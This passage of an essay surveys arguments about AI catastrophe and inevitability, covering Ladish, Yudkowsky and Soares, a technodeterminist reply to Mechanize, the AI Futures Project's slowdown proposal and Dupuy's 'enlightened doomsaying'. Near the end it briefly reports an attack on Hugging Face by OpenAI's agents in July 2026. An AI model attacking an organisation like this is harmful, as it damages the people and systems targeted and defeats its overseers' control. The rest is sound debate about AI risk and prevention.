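Ladish accepts the premises for the sake of argument but finds the framing "demotivating and depressing", and so a poor way to improve the odds. His title refers to card games, in which a losing player looks for "outs", the cards that could still win the game, and plays as if one will come. Yudkowsky had warned that people who assume whatever their plan requires tend to do it repeatedly. A plan that relies on five independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, will work about once in 3,000 tries. A good card player avoids this mistake by remembering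 how unlikely the card is, so the two men may differ mostly in temperament.

The post is closer to fatalism than the book. But Yudkowsky thought survival was out of reach because the problem was very hard and he expected people to handle it badly, not because he thought handling it well would make no difference. In 2022 he placed what hope he had in a surprise that would make the technical problem easier. By 2025 he and Soares were placing their hope in governments.

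### Determinists who fear the result

Some people are worried because they accept much of what developers say about inevitability. *Water Above the Ocean* is a reply to Mechanize by a self-described "technodeterminist", who thinks the way people produce things largely determines the kind of society they have. Growing rice, for example, needs more cooperation than growing wheat because it requires shared irrigation. Governments that live off oil or minerals have less reason to treat their citizens well, because they don't depend on the citizens' work. If AI did all the valuable work, every government would be in that position.

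Mechanize's founders compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley. The reply points out that a lot of the world's water is nowhere near the bottom. Some is in clouds and mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Likewise, the Amish still live without much modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. The essay grants that people may be unable to stop full automation, but argues that they can delay it and influence how it happens. For example, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India did. The essay therefore asks the founders to justify hurrying instead of presenting themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

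That is a fair demand, but the essay's own position fits poorly with its theory. The essay opposes America stopping AI alone, and hopes for a good outcome if democracies control the technology and pass wise laws. But according to its theory, governments treat citizens well largely because they need their work. If AI removes that need, democracies should deteriorate too, however carefully they introduced it. Laws might still protect people who have no economic power, but then technology determines less than the essay claims. If laws can't protect them, the essay's argument gives a stronger reason to want a long delay.

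The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that published a grim forecast of AI development in 2025, drew the second conclusion. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July its researchers proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence would not arrive before 2040. They don't think people can prevent superintelligence for good, but they think the extra years would give people time to prepare.

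### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

Dupuy thinks ordinary conditional warnings are too weak. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he argues that people can know about a danger and still not believe in it, as happened for decades with climate change. They picture the future as a tree with many branches and assume they will end up on one that avoids the disaster. Dupuy proposes treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, so that people take it seriously enough to prevent it. In *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, Childs describes this as an attempt to make doomsaying possible again.

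Dupuy illustrates the idea with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah has grown tired of warning people about a flood they don't believe in. He puts on mourning clothes, and when a crowd asks who has died, he tells them they have. They ask when, and he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to Noah's workshop and offers to help build the ark, "so that it may become false".

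The paradox is that if the carpenter can change the future, Noah was not describing a fixed one. People who believed Noah completely might also go home and wait. Dupuy criticises French writers who predict the collapse of industrial society for encouraging this response. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote that collapse was certain by about 2030 and that people could change its course only marginally. Dupuy replies that telling people collapse is certain discourages them from acting and so makes it more likely. He quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who said that people certain of war help to bring it about, as do people certain of peace, because they grow careless.

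Dupuy's solution starts from the idea that a successful prophet must take people's reactions into account and announce a future that those reactions will bring about. France's post-war economic plans tried to do this by describing a future attractive and credible enough for people to work towards. For a catastrophe, this means announcing a future in which it is avoided, but so narrowly that people go on fearing it. Dupuy's example is the Cold War, when the world came close to nuclear war dozens of times. He suggests that these near misses may have protected people by keeping them from becoming complacent. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 seems to have had this effect on Amodei.

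*Diabolical Diagramming* (2022) offers a simpler version, in which people treat the catastrophe as certain but without a date. In this version, whatever they do to prevent it only postpones it, and it will arrive soon after they relax. Dupuy would not accept this, because he thinks it is inconsistent to call a disaster fixed and then avoid it. He prefers to imagine looking back from a moment after the disaster was due to happen. That may remove the inconsistency, but it is hard to imagine a voter finding it more frightening than a plain warning.

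The main objection in *Diabolical Diagramming* is that the method works only if nearly everyone adopts the same picture of the future. Oil companies have little reason to adopt a picture that would cost them their profits, and some rich people are preparing bunkers instead. The objection applies equally to AI. Trump has called the talk of danger a hoax, and he is unlikely to be moved by hearing a future catastrophe described as if it had already happened.

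Honesty is a problem too. Dupuy admits that the traditional prophet uses a trick, and that it works better on people who don't know about it. Yudkowsky rejected that sort of trick in 2022, arguing that people can't cooperate with those whose words they can't trust. Dupuy answers that a group can adopt the picture openly, as a convention, with everyone aware that the future depends on what they do. But a group that agreed to do this would already take the danger seriously. His method might therefore be more useful after a treaty than before one, because the governments that signed it could begin to doubt they needed it after years without a disaster.
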